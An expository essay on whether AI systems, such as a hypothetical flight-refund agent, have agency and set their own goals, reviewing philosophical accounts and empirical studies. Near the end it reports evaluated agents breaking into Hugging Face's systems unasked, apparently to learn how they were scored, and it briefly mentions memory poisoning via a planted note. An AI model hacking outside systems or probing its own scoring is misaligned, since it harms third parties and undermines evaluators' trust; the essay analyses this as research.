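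This has practical appeal, because a regulator could treat the refund system as an agent without waiting for a theory of mind. Some philosophers also take a similar view. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a "non-intentional" tradition, which holds that genuine agency can occur without prior intentional planning.

Barandiaran and Almendros find the account too liberal. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being pushed towards it by a gust of wind is an event, even if the person ends up in the same place. Floridi's definition relies on the word "action" without explaining how an action differs from any other output. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) finds a related gap in an earlier model by Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which leaves out goal-directedness although people typically design artificial systems to meet objectives. The paper's own four conditions for agency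 are interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Floridi could add a goal to his definition and the refund system would still pass, but he would then have to say whose goal it is, a question he had avoided.

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doesn't accept Floridi's view that the models lack intelligence, and she also questions his view that they are agents. In her view, something is an agent if things can be "up to" it. For instance, it may be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

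Another objection is that a chatbot does nothing alone. The user picks the subject, ignores the bad answers and steers the conversation back when it drifts, so the agency could belong to the user and the chatbot together. This is persuasive for conversation, where the human presence makes the whole arrangement tolerant of faults, as Barandiaran and Almendros note. It is much less persuasive for a refund agent that works through a form while the passenger is at lunch, because she has contributed only a request, about as much as a manager contributes when delegating an errand.

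Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase and call language models "(collective) intelligence without agency". They compare a model to a library that talks. They think its intelligence is real but comes from the people who wrote the training text, labelled the data and corrected the outputs. In their view, calling the model an agent credits it with agency and responsibility that belong to those people. Barandiaran defended a similar view at the Montreal symposium.

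"Collective" is a better description of a model that has learned only from text than of one that has also learned from its own attempts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, reached championship level by playing against itself, and its developers claimed that it improved as they removed human input (Chai and Railton, 2025, *Agency in Humans and AI*). A coding agent that has practised on thousands of repairs falls between a model trained only on text and AlphaZero. Barandiaran and Almendros could drop "collective" for such systems and keep "without agency", because the latter depends on the enactive conditions, not on how the system acquired its skill.

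The two slogans conflict less than they appear to. Floridi uses "agency" to mean operating independently, while Barandiaran and Almendros use it to mean self-government. All three could accept that the refund system completes the form unaided without understanding what a refund is for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should answer for the result, and deciding whether to call the system an agent is a poor way to settle that.

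### Accounts in between

Many philosophers prefer describing what kind of agent a system is to deciding whether it is one. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system an "agency profile" with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Acting for reasons is the contentious dimension. According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, some authors attribute it to AI by no longer requiring reasons to be beliefs and desires in the ordinary mental sense.

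Chai and Railton, in a working paper revised in July 2026, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy in exercising the others. They call these a "functional kind" because they work together to make a certain sort of behaviour possible. A sponge larva has a few of them. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust also has a few. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either "some title" to being an agent. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information to get there.

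Reinforcement learning is a more specific reason to call these systems agents. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that systems trained this way meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons. Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University, was more cautious at the Montreal symposium. She found rudimentary forms of identity, influence and normativity in reinforcement learners, but noted that designers still set the goals and draw the boundary between the learner and its environment.

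In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a threshold for agency rather than a profile, because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. By their definition, an agent need not be alive or conscious. What it does and which goals it forms must always depend on three things: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings) and its external environment. Its actions and goals in turn change all three.

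In 2024 they judged that language models weren't agents yet. They suggested combining a design by Park and colleagues, in which simulated characters keep memories of their own experiences, with tools like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Harnesses that give a model saved notes, a browser and a command line now come close to that combination, so their judgment needs reconsidering.

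The most mathematical proposal comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that an agent's actions come from its own beliefs and desires, that they follow rationally from its picture of the world, and that an observer can trace them back to those internal states. Their model represents beliefs as probabilities over the hidden state of the world and desires as a preference for certain observations. It then selects the course of action that best combines obtaining preferred observations with reducing uncertainty about the world.

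They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze, where the simulated agent may meet cheese or a shock and can go left, go right or first look at a cue. If it has no idea which arm holds the cheese, guessing gives it a 50% chance, while checking a reliable cue first makes success certain. A refund agent does much the same when it opens an email before filling in the form. To measure how much agency a given version has, Wilson and colleagues use "empowerment", the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next:

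$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $O$ is the resulting observation, $I$ is the information that one gives about the other, and $p(a)$ is the probability of the agent choosing each action. If four buttons on the airline's site lead to four different pages, the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, but it falls to zero if the site is down and every button brings up the same error.

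Bergerot makes the good objection that this measure tracks how much control an agent has rather than whether it has a goal. Giving the refund agent the passenger's bank password would raise its empowerment considerably without making it any more committed to getting the refund.

These accounts ask different things of the refund system:

| Account | What the refund system would need | How it does |
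|---|---|---|
| Agency profile | Some level on each of five dimensions | Clearly directed at a goal, with real but narrow impact. Planning is moderate, and acting for reasons is disputed |
| Seven capacities | The capacities working together | Has most of them, though it learns only within its history unless it keeps notes |
| Reinforcement learning | Behaviour shaped by the results of its own actions | Yes, if developers trained it on whole trajectories |
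| History, repertoire and environment | An individual past that affects its goals as well as its methods | Notes from earlier claims can change its methods, but its goal still arrives with each request |
| Active inference | Identifiable beliefs and preferences that cause its actions | Hard to show, because nobody can point to the number that stands for "prefers cash" |

Wilson and colleagues add that an action on someone else's behalf isn't fully autonomous, since it conforms to the other person's mental states. That applies to the refund system, but it would apply equally to a human assistant on the same errand. Chai and Railton describe the limitation better. They note that agency doesn't require goals to come from outside. Animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible than a system that can only look for new ways to reach a fixed goal.

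A drawback of profiles is that they don't show where agency begins. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who spoke at the same symposium, would accept that. He separates minimal agency (adaptive, goal-directed behaviour) from intentional agency (beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (reflecting on those and revising them for reasons), and thinks people should ask which of these matters for the moral question at hand. He also warns against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, since biology and upbringing shape people's goals too. Under his scheme, there is a good case that the refund system has minimal agency, a contested case that it has intentional agency, and very little case that it has rational agency.

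### Must norms come from self-maintenance?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not count the bacterium, the enactive account's model case, as an agent. A single cell regulates itself, they say, but its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind, not on anything the individual has learned. They require an agent's actions to be "authentic", meaning that they stem from its own experience. A refund agent with a long file of notes might come closer to meeting that condition than a bacterium does. But a malicious web page could plant a false note in the file, and actions based on that note would hardly be authentic.

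The example of the bacterium can't by itself show that norms must come from self-maintenance if philosophers disagree about it. Training is the obvious alternative source. Breeders selected a sheepdog's ancestors for herding, and a farmer rewarded the dog for herding well, all for the farmer's benefit. Herding does little to keep the dog alive that being fed wouldn't do. Yet anyone who has watched a sheepdog work would say that it wants to herd the sheep. Selection and reward by others can evidently give an animal goals of its own.

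Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has got that far, because it operates within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That describes a chess program well but a language model only loosely, since developers program a reward and can't be sure which objectives the model picks up from it. Enactivists have the stronger answer that the dog is alive, gets frustrated when the sheep scatter, and herds as part of a life that can go well or badly for it. On this view, the dog was already the kind of thing that can have goals before training gave it a new one.

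That answer works, but it shifts the emphasis from self-maintenance to being affected by success and failure. A model is affected in one plain sense during reinforcement learning, because a failed attempt changes its weights, but not in ordinary use. Taken literally, this would make the refund agent something like an agent during training and an automaton after release, even though it fills in the form the same way in both cases.

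People with severe amnesia suggest that result is wrong. Someone who can't form new memories doesn't learn much from failing to open a jar, but she still wants it open. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves write that the hero of *Memento* uses his notes "to regain the agency that he lost". On a generous reading, they concede that external notes can restore agency. They can reply that the notes work only because he still wants revenge when he reads them. The disagreement is then about whether anything in a language model could count as wanting, which functionalists and enactivists decide by different tests.

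*Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reverses the enactive order of explanation. It says that an agent that doesn't persist can't pursue a goal coherently, and that this is probably why people want to preserve their own agency. On this account, self-preservation is a consequence of having goals, not their source. A satnav is somewhat goal-directed but doesn't try to preserve itself, presumably because it can't represent its own shutdown as an obstacle. The account is plausible for a person with plans, such as a hunger striker who risks her body for a cause. It doesn't explain why a bacterium, which has no plans, stays alive, and it leaves open what makes the original goal the agent's own. Perhaps organisms and machines get their norms in different ways, in which case self-maintenance would be sufficient for having norms but not necessary.

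### Does a screen supply the missing feedback?

A computer-use agent has some form of the feedback loop that Barandiaran and Almendros say is missing, since each click changes what the agent receives next. It is harder to say whether this is the right kind of loop for agency.

When a person turns her head to the left, the scene shifts to the right. Enactive theorists hold that perceiving consists partly in knowing regularities like this, in how sensations change as one moves. Screens have similar regularities. Scrolling down moves the text up, zooming in makes a checkbox larger and hides its neighbours, and opening a menu covers what is beneath it. An agent that scrolls to find a button it can't yet see is using one of these regularities to explore.

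Training matters here as much as the loop itself. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten developed normal visual guidance of its movements. A model trained on stored screenshots is like the kitten in the basket, while one trained by clicking, failing and clicking again is closer to the kitten that walked. Barandiaran and Almendros's description of "passively acquired data" fits the first kind of model much better than the second.

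The feedback loop is still limited. The agent sees nothing between screenshots, so a moving advert can make it fail, and unlike a person's hand, it gets no feedback on the way to a button. Researchers could measure how much the loop contributes by feeding an agent screenshots from somebody else's run. If it carried on regardless, its behaviour would be a memorised routine. If it detected within a step or two that its clicks had stopped having the expected effects, the feedback would be guiding its behaviour. Neither result would show that the refund matters to the agent, but the screen loop does meet the narrower objection about feedback as Barandiaran and Almendros state it.

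### Which thing would be the agent?

A passenger's refund agent and an airline's customer-service agent could argue about a voucher while both running on the same model. If the agent is the model's weights, then a single agent is negotiating with itself and wants opposite things. That seems reason enough to look for a better account of what the agent is.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a general problem for the field. They argue that we must be able to say what something is, and recognise it again later, before asking whether it reasons or plans. They set four conditions. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its environment and from other agents (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a run (continuity) and from one run to the next (persistence), and its descriptions, aims and actions must not contradict one another (consistency). A person's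 body provides the basis for all four, and law and stable institutional practices do so for a company, which has no body.

They trace the difficulty to four features of language models. A model keeps no state between calls, chooses its output partly at random, can react strongly to small changes of wording, and deals with the world only through tokens. Each candidate for being the refund agent runs into some of these:

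- The weights are easy to identify and persist until the developer replaces them. But they serve thousands of users at once and pursue no particular refund.
- A single run has a definite goal and a continuous history. It ends with the confirmation number, though, so tomorrow's claim would be the work of somebody new.
- A persona is the character with a name and a manner that users recognise from one conversation to the next. It may persist across runs, but a different prompt can change it, and it can't click on anything.
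- The model together with its harness, notes and accounts can act, remember and be switched off. Its edges are vague. The browser might be part of it or part of its environment.

The last candidate seems the best for a system that does errands, because it is what a passenger sets up, gives permissions to and complains about. It also addresses part of Perrier and Bennett's case, since the harness supplies the state that the model lacks. They reply that added context only carries text forward, and that whoever curates or shortens the text controls what persists. That is true, and compaction can lose a lot. But a person's memory also drops and rewrites things, so what matters is how much gets lost.

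Replacing an agent's parts raises the old question of whether it is still the same agent. If the developer replaces the model behind the passenger's agent overnight but keeps its notes, she may not notice, or she may find that the agent now accepts vouchers. In the second case, it is for practical purposes a new agent with the old one's notes.

Perrier and Bennett propose measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. For the refund agent, a tester could submit the same claim a hundred times, reorder the emails, swap "money back" for "reimbursement", and count how often the agent still chooses the card over the voucher. Their claim that language-model agents struggle to satisfy *any* criterion of agency looks too strong, because a system that chose the card 99 times out of 100 would be easier to recognise by its conduct than many people. The passenger would have much less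 reason to say the agent had a preference if it chose the card only 60 times.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes things, in particular social settings, rather than a property individuals have in larger or smaller amounts. They draw on linguistic anthropology, pointing to languages whose grammar marks the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", which can show a listener whom the speaker regards as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people came to treat a chatbot as an agent while others, talking to the same kind of chatbot, did not. On their view, if competent observers differ and no further fact would correct them, researchers should study when people attribute agency instead of asking who really has it.

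Barandiaran and Almendros reject this sort of view because a social convention can't determine what a system is. People have attributed intentions to storms, for example. They can also fail to recognize agency where it exists. Alexis Morin-Martel, another speaker in Montreal, described "agentic distrust", in which people get so used to machines that pass for human that they start to suspect human beings of being machines. If agency were only attribution, a person under this suspicion would stop being an agent, when obviously the people who suspect her are mistaken.

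Timaite and Castelle make a stronger case about accountability. Who has to answer for a loss depends partly on social practice, and they warn that companies may benefit if the public comes to blame "agents". They favour what sociologists call social licensing, in which a society decides when to treat a system as an agent that can be held to account.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado reported five experiments on how people assign causation and blame. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short story in which a user, an AI system and some hacked bank accounts lead to financial losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been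 without it.

In the opening study, 50 people read that a user had told the AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. They gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. The next study, with about 160 people, varied what the AI had decided:

| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 62 | 82 |
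| The means: the user told it only to make money | 80 | 51 |
| The means and the goal: it sought power for itself | 78 | 48 |

Choosing the means made a large difference, but choosing the goal as well made no significant further difference, which counts against the view that ordinary people reserve full agency for things that set their own goals. People seem to respond to who decided on the harmful step. The stories mix several factors, though, since the AI that chose the means was also the only party to break a rule in the middle version.

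Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and she did, participants rated her at about 84 and the AI at about 56, although an AI that obeyed the same order had scored only 62. When the AI merely told her to make money and she decided on her own to hack, she scored about 92 and the AI about 27, whereas a person who gave an AI the same instruction had scored 51. People apparently assume that a person can refuse an order, or think up a crime unprompted, in a way that a machine can't.

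Another study, which bears on which part of a system is the agent, split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking of bank accounts and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system chose the means, participants gave the tool a higher score (78) than the model (69). The user's score fell to 25, half what it was when the story described the AI as a single thing. Describing a product as several components may therefore be enough to make its user look less responsible.

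These are ratings of causes and blame, not of agency, and a faulty brake can cause a crash without being an agent. All five studies also use variations on one bank-hacking story, and people may judge differently when the money is their own. The studies do offer some evidence on Timaite and Castelle's worry, because in these stories calling the machine an agent did more to excuse the user than the company that built it. When the user had ordered the hacking and a developer had ignored the results of safety tests, participants rated the developer 78 as a cause, compared with 86 for the user and 54 for the AI. When the AI chose the means and the developer had skipped the tests, the developer's ratings for cause and blame did not change significantly. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged.

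## Do these systems ever set goals of their own?

Suppose an agent gets a passenger a refund for a cancelled flight, then searches her mailbox for other cancelled flights and claims refunds for those too. Nobody asked it to do this, so she may say it now has a goal of its own. She could mean several things by that, and each needs different evidence.

### Four meanings of "own goal"

| Meaning | What it would be in the refund agent | What would count as evidence |
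|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal | It looks for a booking reference because the form requires one | It stops looking if the form no longer requires one |
| Learned proxy | It submits claims because training rewarded submitted claims | It submits them even when this can't get anyone a refund |
| Stable preference | It favours cash over vouchers | It favours cash whatever the wording, company or task, and acts accordingly |
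| Self-given end | It has taken up getting refunds as a purpose | It starts without a prompt, persists despite obstacles, and carries on when nobody steers it that way |

An agent chooses a sub-goal to serve a task that somebody assigned. A learned proxy is a goal the agent picked up because it accompanied success during training. Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories makes proxies likely because it strengthens everything that tends to precede a high score. To tell a sub-goal from a proxy, researchers can make the goal useless for the task, tell the agent, and see whether the agent still pursues it.

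A proxy usually depends on familiar cues. For example, an agent that presses any button labelled "Submit" has a habit tied to that label. An agent that chooses cash on an airline's form, in an email to a hotel and when advising someone about a train ticket has a more general preference. It should also accept some inconvenience to get the cash, such as filling in a longer form.

An agent can have a stable preference without having a goal. A person may choose tea over coffee whenever a host offers both, yet never go out to buy tea. To find a goal of the agent's own, researchers have to stop offering choices and see whether it sets out to get what it prefers. The agent should also be able to reconsider the goal for reasons, because otherwise the goal might be only a proxy that is hard to remove. On the enactive account, pursuing the goal must also help keep the system going.

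### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates sub-goals from proxies. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through mazes written as text. In the prompt, they showed the model the whole maze, marked the goal square and explained what keys and doors did.

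In one version, a locked door blocked the way. In all 100 runs, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Fetching the key was a sub-goal, since the prompt assigned only the goal square.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. Although the model's input showed that there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, which would make collecting keys a learned proxy for progress.

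The evidence for a proxy goal is suggestive but weak. In the maze without a door, the model ignored the useless key in most runs, and 97% of its moves were optimal. In the maze with two routes, collecting the key didn't make the trip any longer, so the key may only have decided between two equally good routes. Nobody has traced the tendency to collect keys to the training data. Researchers could test for that link by training one model with text about games and another without it.

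Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict what was in each square of the maze. It got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its true position. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% were right on the map reconstructed from the probe's predictions. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal correctly using an inaccurate internal map, although some of these matches would happen by chance because there were only four possible moves.

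A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used its map of the maze, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain positions in the text. It is therefore uncertain whether the map affects the moves. Even clear evidence that it does would show only that the model was acting on a goal, and here the goal came from the prompt.

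### Do models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers put each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and then fitted a utility model to the choices. It gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To compare outcomes $a$ and $b$, it divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

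$$z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}$$

The predicted probability that the language model chooses $a$ is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If cash has an average utility of 2 and a voucher has an average utility of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability that the model chooses cash is 84%.

Choices that fit such a formula well are coherent. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, as when a model prefers cash to a voucher, the voucher to air miles, and air miles to cash. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The rate of cycles fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

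In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the first part of this work with seven newer models and got a similar result. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for what they preferred.

In one experiment, each model received a writing task, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Three language models then judged the two texts without knowing which was which. Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance.

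Zhou and Ackerman ruled out two explanations for this result, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges couldn't recognise better work. When they told the models how much the competition mattered and urged them to do well, their text won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. When success would fund something generally harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no sponsor.

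The result for harmful causes complicates the conclusion because it shows that a consequence can affect a model's work. Developers had probably trained the models against those causes, so the effect may be closer to a trained refusal than to a preference about how the world should be. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. The experiment shows that a ranking of outcomes need not motivate a model, just as a person may prefer one charity to another and write equally well for both. It does not show that rankings never affect what a model does.

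These rankings may be less consistent than they look. Utility models of this kind treat a language model as having one underlying ranking, and its inconsistent choices as noise. If the language model chooses cash over a voucher 80% of the time and a voucher over air miles 70% of the time, it should then choose cash over air miles at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B broke this rule on a set of moral dilemmas in ways that noise doesn't explain. The language model may apply different rankings in different comparisons. A single ranking could still predict most of its choices, but what it prefers would depend on the comparison.

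Asking a model what it prefers also differs from observing what it chooses when it takes the choice to be real. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues asked models for their preferences, and cites later research on actual choices that found only moderate coherence. There is good evidence that models give consistent answers about what they prefer, but much weaker evidence that a stable preference guides their conduct across situations.

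### Agents with nothing to do

One might expect a system with goals of its own to pursue them when nobody gives it a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this on six leading models of the time. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly only replied. At the end of each cycle, the harness fed the model's last message back to it and started the next cycle.

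The runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agents set up projects. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, outlined the information it already had about how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave warning scents, wrote a program to simulate it, and found four faults in its own code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One using Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

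These patterns depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Some consistency was to be expected, because Szeider ran the models with little or no randomness in their word choice, but Grok 4 produced all three patterns with the randomness at zero.

The o3 agent's ant project is the most impressive candidate for a goal an agent set for itself, since nobody mentioned ants and the agent kept to the subject throughout the run. But the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so exploring was the assigned task and the project's algorithm was a way of carrying it out. The harness also kept the project going by restarting the model ten times with the notes it had written. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation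 for all three patterns. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session.

A larger study from November 2026, Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore*, found much less activity. The researchers gave ten models folders of working documents from invented public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing a budget. The folders contained problems that an attentive employee might notice, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs, the researchers told the agent "Do what you want", invited it to explore and decide what to do, or told it that it had no assigned task.

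The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote nothing and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading files. In 32.4% they stated that they needed an instruction. When the researchers instead asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

Kozachek and Srivastava did not directly replicate Szeider's study. They used mostly smaller models and counted files and self-chosen tasks, whereas Szeider's agents had only notes and messages, so an essay in a note counted as activity. The agents in the newer study also couldn't ask anyone questions. But both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's, it spent ten cycles reflecting on itself. In the newer one, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, and it produced something in only 32% of runs.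 A model with a goal of its own should pursue it in both settings, but Sonnet 4 seems to have taken its direction from the prompt and the documents.

Newer models may show more initiative. Kozachek and Srivastava later tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved almost as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4, worked on at least one of the hidden problems in 87% of runs, though in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. It had been told to find work, so these were sub-goals, but they required more judgement than filling in a form.

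*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by chance and that open-ended curiosity would require them to come up with their own subjects to investigate. Some programs do generate their own goals, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that an engineered signal, such as novelty or progress in learning, still defines what counts as development for them. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a more ordinary example, an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It selects tasks the user may not have requested, but only from routines its programmers built in and within preset limits.

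### Agents that have to earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the imaginary refund agent whose fees pay for its server. The researchers used Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency as a guide and ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every call to a model used part of a budget. An agent that ran out of money would stop running, which the researchers called operational death.

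The agents could rewrite the files that described their identities, which the harness loaded each time it woke them. One agent, sami, was using most of its daily budget by waking every five minutes at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose its name and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self to wake up. The agents also built websites, composed music and set up a system for vouching for one another.

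At first, though, the agents mostly reacted to messages. They ran on OpenClaw, whose default prompt included the sentence "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or power. In late April the researchers deleted both, described the agents as artificial life instead, and changed the labels in their conversation records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Activity that no recent message had triggered then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate behavior that emerged by itself from behavior that the new description suggested.

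None of the agents earned enough to survive on its initial balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance. It was the first money any of the agents had earned by itself. Earning money was difficult partly because many sites require a phone number or proof that the user is human. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that solves an assigned problem well is much worse at finding and solving problems that would help it persist.

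OpenLife is the best available candidate for a system with a goal of its own, because its agents worked for months without assigned tasks and partly wrote the instructions that guided them. Their allowance doesn't rule this out, since many people with their own goals live on someone else's money. The prompt is a bigger problem, because if an agent stays inactive when told it has no independent goals and becomes active when told it is alive, its activity may be another way of following instructions. Researchers could test this by restoring the original prompt while leaving the agents their notes and self-descriptions. If the agents kept trying to earn a living, the goal would have become at least partly independent of the people who suggested it.

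### The Autonomous Agency Scale

In July 2026 the independent researcher Samuel Presgraves proposed a way to score self-directed behaviour. Presgraves, in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rates a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time, social behaviour and the formation of goals:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Nothing without direct input |
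| 1 | Responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers |
| 2 | Conditioned | Follows rules or schedules |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its situation within limits |
| 4 | Self-directed | Starts activity from its internal state and sets sub-goals |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals |

Each dimension gets two scores, one for when a user has engaged the system and one for when it is idle. To score 4 while idle, a system must pass Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system's internal state still leads it to do anything. A daily news summary doesn't pass, because it stops when someone deletes the schedule. GenericAgent's overnight work wouldn't pass either, because the user's absence triggers it.

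Presgraves scored six systems:

| System | Average when engaged | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Agents such as Claude Code can do a lot by themselves during a task but almost nothing between tasks, as the gap between the two columns shows. METR's time horizons don't capture this difference, since they measure only what a system can do after somebody has given it a task.

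Presgraves has applied the levels to six systems, but nobody has validated them. He was the only rater, and he also developed Airi, the system that scored highest. He assessed Airi over eleven months of use and the other five provisionally, mainly from their documentation. Nobody knows whether a second rater would give the same scores. Presgraves discloses all this and describes the scale as a structured descriptive framework. No system reached level 5, the level closest to self-government, in any dimension.

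Timers are also a problem for the Idle-Gap Test. A language model does nothing until software runs it, so every agent that acts while idle needs a timer. Presgraves allows a timer if it only provides computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next. Airi has such a timer, but Presgraves acknowledges that a rater who rejected this distinction would lower the affected scores to 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 fell to 2, its average would drop from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

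The distinction is reasonable, because a person's regular heartbeat doesn't make her thoughts scheduled. But a developer can design the internal state too. Suppose a program keeps a number called "loneliness" that rises every hour, and it sends a message when the number reaches 10. The message comes from the program's internal state, but the developer decided that the program should seek company. Passing the test would show that a system starts things by itself, but researchers would still have to ask how it got its goal and whether it could give that goal up.

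### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Finding out how a test works is most naturally explained as a sub-goal, since an agent that knows what the scorer checks is more likely to pass. It could also be a learned proxy, because training rewards agents for passing the checks in scoring programs and may have taught them to investigate a scorer whether or not this helps with the task. The key experiment suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could give similar agents a task, truthfully tell them that nobody will score it, and see whether they still look for a scorer. If they did, a proxy would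 be the better explanation.

METR's finding does not show that the agents had a stable preference, which would require similar conduct in many unrelated settings. It is even weaker evidence that they set a goal of their own. An agent with its own goal would have reasons to continue after the evaluation ended and the score no longer mattered. These agents' apparent purpose depended on a test that other people had designed.

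The attack was unassigned only in that nobody had asked for that particular step. A contractor who cuts through a neighbour's fence to finish a job sooner does something nobody asked for, but he is still working on his client's job. Self-government would mean that the agents had some say in what they were trying to achieve, as well as how to achieve it. The distinction does not change how dangerous the behaviour is, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whichever kind of goal lay behind it.

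### Should anyone want self-set goals?

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of self-set norms may be an intended safety feature, because a being that creates its own norms can revolt. OpenClaw's default prompt lends this some support, since it was evidently written to discourage independent goals. But the safety feature is fragile if the next developer can delete it.

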